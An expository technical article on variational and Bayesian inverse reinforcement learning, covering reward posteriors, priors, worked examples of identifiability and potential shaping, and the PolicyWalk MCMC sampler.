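# Variational Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: approximating the posterior over reward functions from demonstrations

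## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward function it appears to pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. Someone who cannot spell out what careful driving consists of can usually still drive carefully, and IRL uses their driving as evidence about the reward function. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) lists applications in robotics, Google Maps navigation and autonomous driving, including vehicles in heavy real-world traffic.

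Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Bayesian IRL therefore infers a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, rather than a single function as other methods do. This posterior has a closed form only in a few special cases. Variational methods approximate it by taking a simpler family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and using optimisation to search for the member closest to the true posterior.

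### States, actions and values

IRL, like reinforcement learning, models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

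For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of three rooms, with a charger in the right-hand one. The rooms are the states, and the actions are "left" and "right". Every move succeeds, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1. A robot with slipping wheels might move with probability 0.9 and stay put with probability 0.1. Going from the middle room to the charger earns a reward of 10 and ends the task. Every other move earns nothing, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

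The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In the middle room, "right" has a $Q^*$ of 10. "Left" earns no reward and the robot has to come back, so it collects the 10 two steps later and $Q^*$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 8.1$. The wrong move still has a high value despite its zero reward because the robot can recover from it.

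The Bellman equation ties these values together:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

For "right" in the left-hand room, the equation gives $0 + 0.9 \times \max(10,\ 8.1) = 9$. Computing values from rewards means solving the equation for all states at once, because each value depends on others. If the values are already known, a single subtraction recovers the reward, here $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. Several methods in later sections take advantage of this difference.

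### The inverse problem

Rudolf Kalman formulated inverse optimal control, a close relative of IRL, in 1964. Machine learning researchers adopted Stuart Russell's version, which he defined in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his definition as the problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

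Two years after that definition, Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) is optimal. The set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, leaves only a few states with a nonzero reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations.

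A small experiment shows why it is risky to pick one candidate reward function and discard the rest. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) places an agent in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid. The goal, in the top right corner, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The square between the two corners gives a reward of −30, so a sensible agent walks around it. The researchers sampled from the posterior over rewards given 50 steps of demonstration. The samples clustered around the true reward for most squares, but for the goal they included both positive and mildly negative values. The agent may be heading for the goal because the goal is good, or because every other square is unpleasant and reaching the goal ends the episode. The goal's reward was negative only in samples where other squares had negative rewards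 too.

A method that returns a single reward function has to choose one of these explanations. On the original grid the choice doesn't matter, because both explanations lead to the same walk. It does matter if we add a second exit, worth nothing, next to the starting square, because an agent that wants to get out would take that exit and one that wants the corner would walk past it.

Having few demonstrations adds to the uncertainty this ambiguity creates, and a posterior represents both sources. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), which uses medical data, describes two practical uses of the posterior. Its spread shows where in the state space the demonstrations carry no information, which can guide further data collection. It also provides a measure of confidence in the reward, which a cautious policy needs. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with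 Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applies the data-collection idea to a grid with mud, water and lava whose rewards are unknown. The algorithm uses its current distribution over the three rewards to find the square from which the next demonstration would be most informative.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Ramachandran and Amir formulated the problem in Bayesian terms. They start from a prior $p(r)$, the probability distribution over reward functions before any demonstration. They also need a likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations under each candidate reward, which requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise accumulated reward and is not, for instance, exploring at random. They also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, so each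 choice depends only on the current state.

The larger $Q^*(s,a)$ is, the likelier the demonstrator should be to choose $a$. In the notation now usual,

$$p(a\mid s,r) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

A demonstrator who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach optimality. The robot in the middle room, with values of 10 and 8.1, goes right 87% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.7% of the time at $\beta = 3$. Under this model, mistakes that lose more value are less likely. That seems a reasonable first guess about people, and a later section covers what happens when it is wrong. Bajgar and colleagues note that most work in the area assumes $\beta$ is known.

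Because the choices are independent once the values are fixed, the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is a product over its state-action pairs:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Bayes' theorem then gives the reward posterior, the distribution over reward functions after the demonstrations:

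$$p(r\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid r)\,p(r)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid r)\,p(r)\,dr.$$

Ramachandran and Amir wrote the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, $Z$. But the denominator depends on the reward, because it contains the value of every available action, and later papers write it out in full. The two-action example below shows how much the denominator matters.

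A demonstration also records where each action led, so the probability of the full record includes a factor $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ for every step, which the action likelihood omits. Bajgar and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that these factors can be dropped because the reward does not affect where an action leads once the demonstrator has taken it. The product of these factors is therefore the same number $c$ for every candidate reward. The numerator of Bayes' theorem becomes $c$ times the action likelihood times the prior, and the denominator is the integral of the same expression over rewards, so $c$ cancels.

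The dynamics of the environment still enter the likelihood through $Q^*$, because the value of an action depends on where it leads. The transition probabilities cancel only if they stay fixed during the inference. If a researcher infers them together with the reward, they differ from candidate to candidate and must remain in the likelihood.

### What a prior claims

When there are few demonstrations and many reward functions fit them well, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. The simplest priors treat each state's reward as independent. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ when no other information is available. An independent Gaussian prior centred on zero adds the assumption that most rewards are moderate. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability that a reward is above 3 or below $-3$ is about 0.3%.

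In many problems, a few states matter a lot and most hardly matter. A sparse prior such as the Laplacian, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, suits these problems better than a Gaussian. When both have mean zero and variance 1, the Laplacian gives more probability to rewards within 0.1 of zero (13% against 8%) and to rewards larger than 3 in magnitude (1.4% against 0.3%). Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is available, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplacian prior. The preference for small rewards in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper was therefore already a prior, though their algorithm kept only the peak of the posterior.

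The least plausible assumption in these priors is often that rewards are independent across states. If one patch of road is bad to drive on, the next patch probably is too. A Gaussian process prior expresses this by giving the rewards of any finite set of states a joint Gaussian distribution, $r \sim \mathcal{N}(0,K)$, where the matrix $K$ assigns high covariance to similar states. Suppose the rewards of two neighbouring states each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Learning that the first reward is 2 then raises the expected value of the second from 0 to 1.8, even if no demonstration visited the second state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) uses a separate Gaussian process for the rewards of each action, and Chan and van der Schaar also use a Gaussian process prior, mostly for simplicity. But if the similarity measure is poor, the prior spreads errors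 between states just as readily.

Ramachandran and Amir tested how much a well-chosen prior helps in simulated adventure games, where an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Neighbouring states in these games tend to have related rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked. They encoded this tendency in a prior based on the Ising model from statistical physics, and recovered the rewards much better than with uniform or independent Gaussian priors.

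### From the posterior to one answer

To choose a policy, a user usually summarises the posterior by its mean, the average reward function. The mean minimises the expected squared error of the estimate. Ramachandran and Amir also show that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

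They tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated imperfect demonstrators, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was substantially closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. Part of the advantage in reward error is expected because the posterior mean is designed to minimise that kind of error. The better policies are stronger evidence for the method, although both demonstrators were programs rather than people.

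The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a 2011 result of Choi and Kim that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward can be inconsistent with the demonstrations, because the mean averages over a potentially infinite number of rewards under which the demonstrator's actions would have been mistakes. This is compatible with Ramachandran and Amir's result, which concerns average loss over the posterior and does not guarantee that the policy will reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. A policy with a small average loss can still have a disastrous loss under some plausible reward, so assessing that risk requires the spread of the posterior as well as its mean.

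### A posterior small enough to check by hand

Suppose a demonstrator faces the same choice between two actions ten times. Action 1 gives reward $r_1$ and action 2 gives reward $r_2$. The choice has no later effects, so $Q^*$ for each action equals its reward. The rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\beta = 1$. The demonstrator takes action 1 eight times.

Write $d = r_1 - r_2$ for the difference between the rewards and $u = r_1 + r_2$ for their sum. The probability of choosing action 1 is

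$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(d),$$

which depends on the difference alone. Under the prior, $d$ and $u$ both have mean 0 and variance $1 + 1 = 2$. Their covariance is the variance of $r_1$ minus the variance of $r_2$, which is zero, and for jointly Gaussian quantities zero covariance means independence. The exact posterior, up to a normalising constant, is therefore

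$$p(d,u\mid\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \sigma(d)^8\,(1-\sigma(d))^2\,e^{-d^2/4} \times e^{-u^2/4}.$$

The sum appears only in the last factor, which is its prior, so its posterior after the ten choices is the same as its prior, and observing more choices would not change it.

The demonstrations do change the distribution of the difference $d$. Its posterior peaks where the slope of the log density is zero: $8 - 10\,\sigma(d) - d/2 = 0$. The solution is $d \approx 1.08$, where $\sigma(d) \approx 0.746$ and both $8 - 7.46$ and $d/2$ are about 0.54. Without the prior, the peak would be at $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, where the demonstrator picks action 1 exactly 80% of the time. The prior pulls it towards zero. The variance of a Gaussian approximation at the peak is the reciprocal of the curvature there. The curvature is $10\,\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d)) + 1/2 \approx 2.39$, so the variance is about 0.42, down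 from 2 under the prior.

Because only one dimension is left, numerical integration gives the exact figures as well:

| Quantity | Prior mean (variance) | Gaussian approximation at the peak | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, $r_1 - r_2$ | 0 (2) | 1.08 (0.42) | 1.16 (0.45) |
| Sum, $r_1 + r_2$ | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| $r_1$ | 0 (1) | 0.54 (0.60) | 0.58 (0.61) |
| $r_2$ | 0 (1) | −0.54 (0.60) | −0.58 (0.61) |
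| Correlation of $r_1$ and $r_2$ | 0 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The approximation is decent but not exact. The true posterior of the difference is skewed to the right, so its mean lies above its peak. The probability that action 1 is better is about 97% under the true posterior and 95% under the approximation.

The rows for the separate rewards show that each keeps about 60% of its prior variance, so we can be fairly sure which action the demonstrator prefers and still know little about what either action is worth. Observing more choices could not push that figure below half, because the uncertainty about the sum would remain. The rewards were independent before the demonstrations but have a correlation of about 0.65 after them, so someone who later learned that $r_1$ was higher than expected should raise their estimate of $r_2$ too. An approximation that treats the two rewards as independent cannot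 represent this correlation.

The example also shows what the denominator of the likelihood does. Without it, the likelihood would be $\exp(8r_1 + 2r_2)$, which grows with both rewards. The posterior would then peak at $r_1 = 8$ and $r_2 = 2$, so the sum would appear to be 10 even though the demonstrator's choices carry no information about it.

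## What demonstrations cannot settle

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would single it out. Usually they only narrow the possibilities to a set of reward functions that all predict the same behaviour, and the reward is then partially identifiable. In the two-action example above, observing more choices would have determined the difference between the two rewards but never their sum. When actions have later effects, the quantities that demonstrations leave undetermined are harder to spot because they mix immediate and future rewards.

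Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B, and in each it can stay or switch to the other. Any action taken in B earns a reward of 1, any action taken in A earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying in B forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Switching from A to B and staying there is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and staying in A for one step before switching is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Leaving B and coming straight back is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. In both states the better action is worth 0.9 more than the other, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ picks it 71% of the time.

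An observer who sees 100 choices in state A can estimate that difference of 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.22. With 10,000 choices, the error falls to about 0.02. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the observed choice frequencies converge to the demonstrator's true policy as long as the demonstrator keeps returning to every state. More data therefore removes this part of the uncertainty, but the rewards remain uncertain even when the observer knows the policy perfectly, as we assume from here on.

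### How many numbers stay free

Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann choice probabilities gives

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(a'\mid s)} = \beta\,\bigl[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a')\bigr].$$

If we know $\beta$, we can use the policy to calculate the difference between any two action values in the same state, but not the values themselves, because adding the same amount to every action value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

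With $|A|$ actions there are $|A|-1$ independent differences per state, so the policy determines $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers. A reward function $r(s,a)$ has $|S||A|$ numbers. That leaves $|S|$ numbers free, one for each state, which is the count Cao and colleagues give. The two-state world has four rewards, and perfect knowledge of the policy leaves two numbers free. In a world with 100 states and four actions, 100 of the 400 numbers stay free.

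### Potential shaping

The free numbers correspond to potential shaping, a transformation that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, it adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. An agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when it enters $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ on its next step. Discounting reduces that loss to $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so the two cancel. Over a whole path, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, and no later choice can affect it.

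If $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 5$ in the two-state world, switching from A to B adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ to the reward, staying in B subtracts $5 - 4.5 = 0.5$, and leaving B subtracts 5.

| State and action | Original reward | Original $Q^*$ | Shaped reward | Shaped $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| A, switch | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B, switch | 1 | 9.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

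The demonstrator behaves identically under both reward functions, because shaping lowers both action values in B by 5 and leaves the differences of 0.9 unchanged. Yet the functions look very different. Under the original, being in B is good whatever the agent does there, while the shaped one gives a bonus for arriving in B and a penalty for leaving.

Potential shaping also accounts for all of the ambiguity in $r(s,a)$ when $\beta$ is known. If two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy, their action values have equal differences within each state, so $Q_2^*(s,a) = Q_1^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for some $\Phi$. Putting this into the Bellman equation and solving for the reward gives

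$$r_2(s,a) = r_1(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

which is potential shaping averaged over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general version in which the reward may also depend on the state where the action lands. A second freedom then appears. Any change that keeps the expected reward of each action the same, such as paying more for one outcome and less for another, is also invisible in the policy.

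Their theorem covers soft-optimal demonstrators as well, the standard model in maximum-entropy IRL. A soft-optimal demonstrator earns a bonus for acting randomly, so the maximum in the Bellman equation becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q(s',a'))$. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also chooses randomly, but values each action as if all its later choices would be optimal. The two models generally predict different behaviour for the same reward, yet they leave the same transformations undetermined. For the soft-optimal model, Cao and colleagues write out every reward compatible with a policy $\pi$:

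$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $v$ can be any function of the state, and each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward, for which $v$ is the value function. Setting $v = 0$ leaves only the logarithm of the policy, divided by $\beta$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this reward as a stand-in for the true one. If a soft-optimal demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes one action 71% of the time and the other 29%, rewards of $\ln 0.71 \approx -0.34$ and $\ln 0.29 \approx -1.24$ reproduce the behaviour exactly. Under these rewards every state is worth zero, so the demonstrator has no reason to look ahead. An agent that plans ahead and one that considers only immediate rewards can therefore behave identically in a given environment.

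### Reward scale and β

The argument so far assumes that $\beta$ is known. If it is unknown, demonstrations also cannot determine the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies every $Q^*$ by $c$, and the choice probabilities depend only on the product $\beta Q^*$, so dividing $\beta$ by $c$ leaves them unchanged. A more careful demonstrator with $\beta = 3$ who earns 1 per step in B therefore behaves exactly like a less careful one with $\beta = 1$ who earns 3.

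The usual remedy is to fix $\beta$, often at 1, and express the rewards in the resulting units. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong value of $\beta$ does not change the ranking of policies under the inferred reward, because it only rescales that reward. The wrong value does matter when someone compares how much two demonstrators have at stake, or adds the inferred reward to another quantity, such as a cost in money.

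A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who makes none. In the two-state world, a perfectly optimal demonstrator always heads for B and stays there. This shows which action is better but not by how much, and it fits many more rewards than potential shaping and rescaling can produce from the true one. Skalse and Abate show that, outside trivial cases, an optimal policy does not determine how the reward ranks the other policies, while a Boltzmann-rational policy does. The extra information comes from how often the demonstrator makes each mistake, so it is only as reliable as the assumed model of mistakes, which a later section examines.

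### Assumptions and data that narrow the set

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Shaping adds $\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')$, which generally differs between actions, so most shaped versions of a state-only reward are no longer state-only. The exceptions are potentials whose expected value at the next step is the same whatever the agent does. Cao and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $a_0$ any reference action. Demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to an added constant if and only if the constant functions are the only solutions $\Phi$ of

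$$(P_a - P_{a_0})\,\Phi = 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

They prove it for soft-optimal demonstrators, and it carries over to Boltzmann-rational ones because the set of compatible rewards has the same form.

The two-state world satisfies the condition. From A the agent can reach either state, so any potential with $\Phi(A) \neq \Phi(B)$ would give its two actions different rewards. The condition fails in a world that alternates between day and night states regardless of the agent's actions. Subtracting 1 from every daytime reward and adding 0.9 to every night-time reward would then leave behaviour unchanged. When transitions are deterministic, two states are linked if different actions from the same state lead to them, and Cao and colleagues' condition holds exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

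Demonstrations can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the state. In the two-state world, that assumption implies that the demonstrator prefers ending up in B equally strongly from either state, because the value difference is always $0.9\,(V(B) - V(A))$, where $V$ is the value of the best action. If the demonstrator moved towards B 71% of the time from A but stayed in B 95% of the time, no state-only reward would fit both rates.

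Observing the same reward at work under a second discount factor or a second set of transition probabilities also helps. An alternative reward must then be a shaped version of the true one in both settings. Writing $\tilde\gamma$, $\tilde p$ and $\tilde\Phi$ for the second setting, this requires

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') = \tilde\Phi(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde\Phi(s')$$

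for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if this equation forces at least one of the potentials to be constant. There are $|S||A|$ equations and $2|S|$ unknowns, and constant potentials always solve them, so the test is whether the system has rank $2|S|-1$.

The two-state world passes this test when a second demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original reward, the better action is worth 0.5 more than the other in each state, and the second demonstrator takes it 62% of the time. Under the shaped reward, it is worth 2.5 more, and the demonstrator takes it 92% of the time. A few dozen choices would usually be enough to tell these rewards apart. With a discount factor of 0.89, however, the two predictions would be 70.9% and 71.9%, and telling them apart would take thousands of choices. Cao and colleagues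 note more generally that the result is stable only if the system of equations is well conditioned.

The discount factors must be known too. Van der Laan and colleagues, citing Rolland and colleagues (2022) among others, note that identifying a discount factor from choices needs further assumptions or information.

A known deadline can provide the same kind of information as a second demonstrator. On the last step only immediate rewards matter, apart from any known terminal reward, so the choice shows how the rewards of the available actions differ. One step earlier, the choice also depends on which next state is worth more. In the two-state world, a two-step deadline determines the reward up to a constant, provided the reward does not change over time. In general, Cao and colleagues require that the agent can reach every state by a common time and that different action sequences produce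 $|S|$ linearly independent patterns of expected discounted time spent in the states.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can choose the environments, as a psychologist might design several mazes for the same mouse. They assume an optimal demonstrator and a state-only reward. Each environment adds linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, which can rule out rewards that satisfied the earlier ones. If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of environments is enough to identify the reward up to positive rescaling and an added constant. Those ambiguities always remain because they don't change optimal behaviour in any environment. The all-zero reward noted by Ng and Russell also always remains, but Amin and Singh exclude it by definition. Cao and colleagues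 attribute a similar result, also up to scale and a constant, to a 2017 paper by Amin, Jiang and Singh.

Normalisation can always select a unique reward, but that reward is correct only if the true reward satisfies the same constraints. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing the average reward in each state, under any chosen reference policy, selects exactly one compatible reward, because it places $|S|$ constraints on $|S|$ free numbers. The simplest version gives one action a reward of zero in every state. In the two-state world, setting "stay" to zero yields a reward of 9 for switching into B and −9 for switching out. Setting "switch" to zero instead yields −0.47 for staying in A and 0.47 for staying in B. Both rewards reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, but neither is the true reward. If doing nothing really brings no immediate reward or penalty, setting it to zero reflects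 a fact about the world. Otherwise it is a convention, like the least-squares rule that *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses to select one compatible reward.

Other kinds of evidence can settle what demonstrations leave open. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, if the comparisons follow the Boltzmann model with a known $\beta$. Some of these comparisons are between a single transition and an empty piece of behaviour, and they identify the absolute level of the reward.

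### Whether a posterior resolves the ambiguity

Bayesian IRL can look like a solution to all this, since it returns one posterior instead of an arbitrary member of the set. Part of that is right. With a proper prior, Bayes' theorem gives a unique, well-defined posterior even when the data cannot identify the reward. (A flat prior with no bounds would not do, because the posterior would spread over infinitely many equally good rewards and could not integrate to 1.)

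It does not follow that the posterior closes in on the true reward as data accumulates. Under a correct model, and with a prior that does not rule out the truth, it closes in on the set of rewards that share the demonstrator's policy. Two members of that set, $r_1$ and $r_2$, give every possible dataset the same likelihood, so

$$\frac{p(r_1\mid\mathcal{D})}{p(r_2\mid\mathcal{D})} = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid r_1)\,p(r_1)}{p(\mathcal{D}\mid r_2)\,p(r_2)} = \frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}.$$

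Their relative probability is the same after a million demonstrations as before the first. Inside the set, the posterior repeats the prior.

The two-state world shows how large the effect is. Give the four rewards independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, and suppose unlimited demonstrations have established the two value differences of 0.9. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values of the best action in each state, the rewards must have the form

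$$\begin{aligned} r(A,\text{stay}) &= 0.1\,v_A - 0.9, & r(A,\text{switch}) &= v_A - 0.9\,v_B,\\ r(B,\text{stay}) &= 0.1\,v_B, & r(B,\text{switch}) &= v_B - 0.9\,v_A - 0.9, \end{aligned}$$

with $v_A$ and $v_B$ free. Restricting the prior to rewards of this form gives the exact posterior. The table shows its means and standard deviations for a prior centred on 0 and for one centred on 1.

| State and action | True reward | Posterior, prior centred on 0 | Posterior, prior centred on 1 |
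|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −0.47 ± 0.50 | 0.53 ± 0.50 |
| A, switch | 0 | 0.03 ± 0.87 | 1.03 ± 0.87 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.47 ± 0.50 | 1.47 ± 0.50 |
| B, switch | 1 | −0.03 ± 0.87 | 0.97 ± 0.87 |

Even with unlimited data, moving the prior mean by 1 moves every posterior mean by exactly 1. The total variance falls from 4 to 2, one unit for each of the two numbers the policy determines. The average of the four rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both the prior and the posterior.

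Demonstrations can still change the estimate of a single reward, as the table shows, because each reward combines quantities that demonstrations determine with quantities they don't. They can also change the estimate of an undetermined quantity if the prior correlates it with a determined one. For example, someone who believes that agents with strong preferences also tend to have high rewards overall will revise their estimate of the overall level after seeing strong preferences. That revision comes from the assumed correlation, which no demonstration can test.

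A better prior can resolve the remaining ambiguity to the extent that it is true. For example, under a prior that gives both actions in a state the same reward, B must be worth exactly 1 more per step than A, and only the overall level stays uncertain. This prior is equivalent to the state-only assumption. Bayesian inference makes such assumptions explicit and represents the ambiguity, but does not remove it. To see how much the demonstrations contributed, one can compare the posterior with the prior or repeat the inference under a second reasonable prior. The same check applies to claims of reduced ambiguity in language models, which a later section discusses.

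### When the remaining ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless if the reward is only used to choose a policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Shaping subtracts the expected potential of the starting state from the value of every policy, so the differences between policies don't change. Starting in B, the policy of always staying is worth 10 under the original reward and the policy of always switching is worth 5.26. Under the shaped reward they are worth 5 and 0.26, so the difference is still 4.74. Skalse and Abate prove that all rewards compatible with a given Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy rank policies in the same order, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The posterior over rewards can therefore be wide even when the best policy is nearly certain.

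The argument also extends to some changes in the agent's options. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, for soft-optimal agents, the log-policy reward still predicts behaviour correctly when an action becomes unavailable, such as a treatment that a hospital no longer offers, if the remaining actions have the same effects as before.

If the effects of actions change, two rewards that no demonstration in the original environment could distinguish can make opposite actions optimal. Suppose the door from A to B jams, so that an agent that tries to switch from A stays there. Under the true reward, an agent in B should stay for a value of 10, because leaving is worth only 1. But the shaped reward in the first table still gives 4.5 each time the agent chooses "switch" in A. Choosing it forever is worth $4.5/(1-0.9) = 45$, so leaving B is worth $-4 + 0.9 \times 45 = 36.5$, far more than staying.

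Changing the discount factor can do the same. With $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = -5$, shaping produces another reward that fits the original demonstrator perfectly. An agent that optimizes this reward with a discount factor of 0.5 would leave B and settle in A, whereas under the true reward it would leave A and settle in B.

Skalse and Abate prove that such failures can occur for any true reward if rewards may depend on the next state. However small the change in the transition probabilities, some compatible reward ranks policies about as differently as their distance measure allows. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time and has an average reward of 0. A reward of −100 for success and 900 for failure has the same average, $-90 + 90 = 0$. If the success rate falls to 80%, the average jumps to $-80 + 180 = 100$. Larger rewards could make this jump as large as we like. Skalse and Abate point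 out that the theorem does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action. Transfer can still fail under that restriction, as the jammed door shows, because its rewards depend only on the state and action.

These are worst-case results, and a prior concentrated on moderate rewards gives almost no weight to a reward of 900. The posterior can then give the probability of a failure. In the two-state world, under the Gaussian prior with variance 1, the posterior probability that an agent in B should leave once the door has jammed is about 23%. It is 40% if the prior standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, and zero under the state-only prior. Unlimited demonstrations with a working door are compatible with all three figures, so relying on any one of them for the jammed door means relying on the prior.

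## Why the exact posterior is expensive to compute

Two obstacles make the reward posterior hard to compute. The first is the normalising constant $p(\mathcal{D})$, which is an integral over every possible reward function. In the ten-choice example above, the integral had one dimension, so a computer could evaluate it numerically. With 100 states and one reward for each, even a coarse grid of ten values per reward would have $10^{100}$ points. The second obstacle is planning, because the likelihood depends on $Q^*$, and evaluating it for one candidate reward requires solving the Bellman equation for every state.

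Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets around the integral. An MCMC sampler takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. From the current reward $r$ it proposes a nearby reward $r'$ and moves there with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid r')\,p(r')}{p(\mathcal{D}\mid r)\,p(r)}\right\}.$$

The normalising constant cancels in this ratio. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the rewards it visits serve as samples from the posterior. But the ratio still contains the likelihood of the proposed reward, so each proposal requires solving a new planning problem.

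### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir designed their sampler, PolicyWalk, to make that planning cheaper. It works on rewards that depend only on the state and lie on a grid:

1. Pick a random reward function and find its optimal policy by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to better actions.
2. Propose a random neighbouring reward function on the grid.
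3. Compute the action values of the current policy under the proposed reward.
4. If another action now beats the policy's choice in any state, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy.
5. Accept or reject the proposal with the probability above, and return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 reduce the computation. For a fixed policy $\pi$ with transition matrix $P_\pi$, the state values are $V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r$, which is linear in the rewards and can be computed without searching over policies. When the optimal policy does change, it usually changes only slightly, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough.

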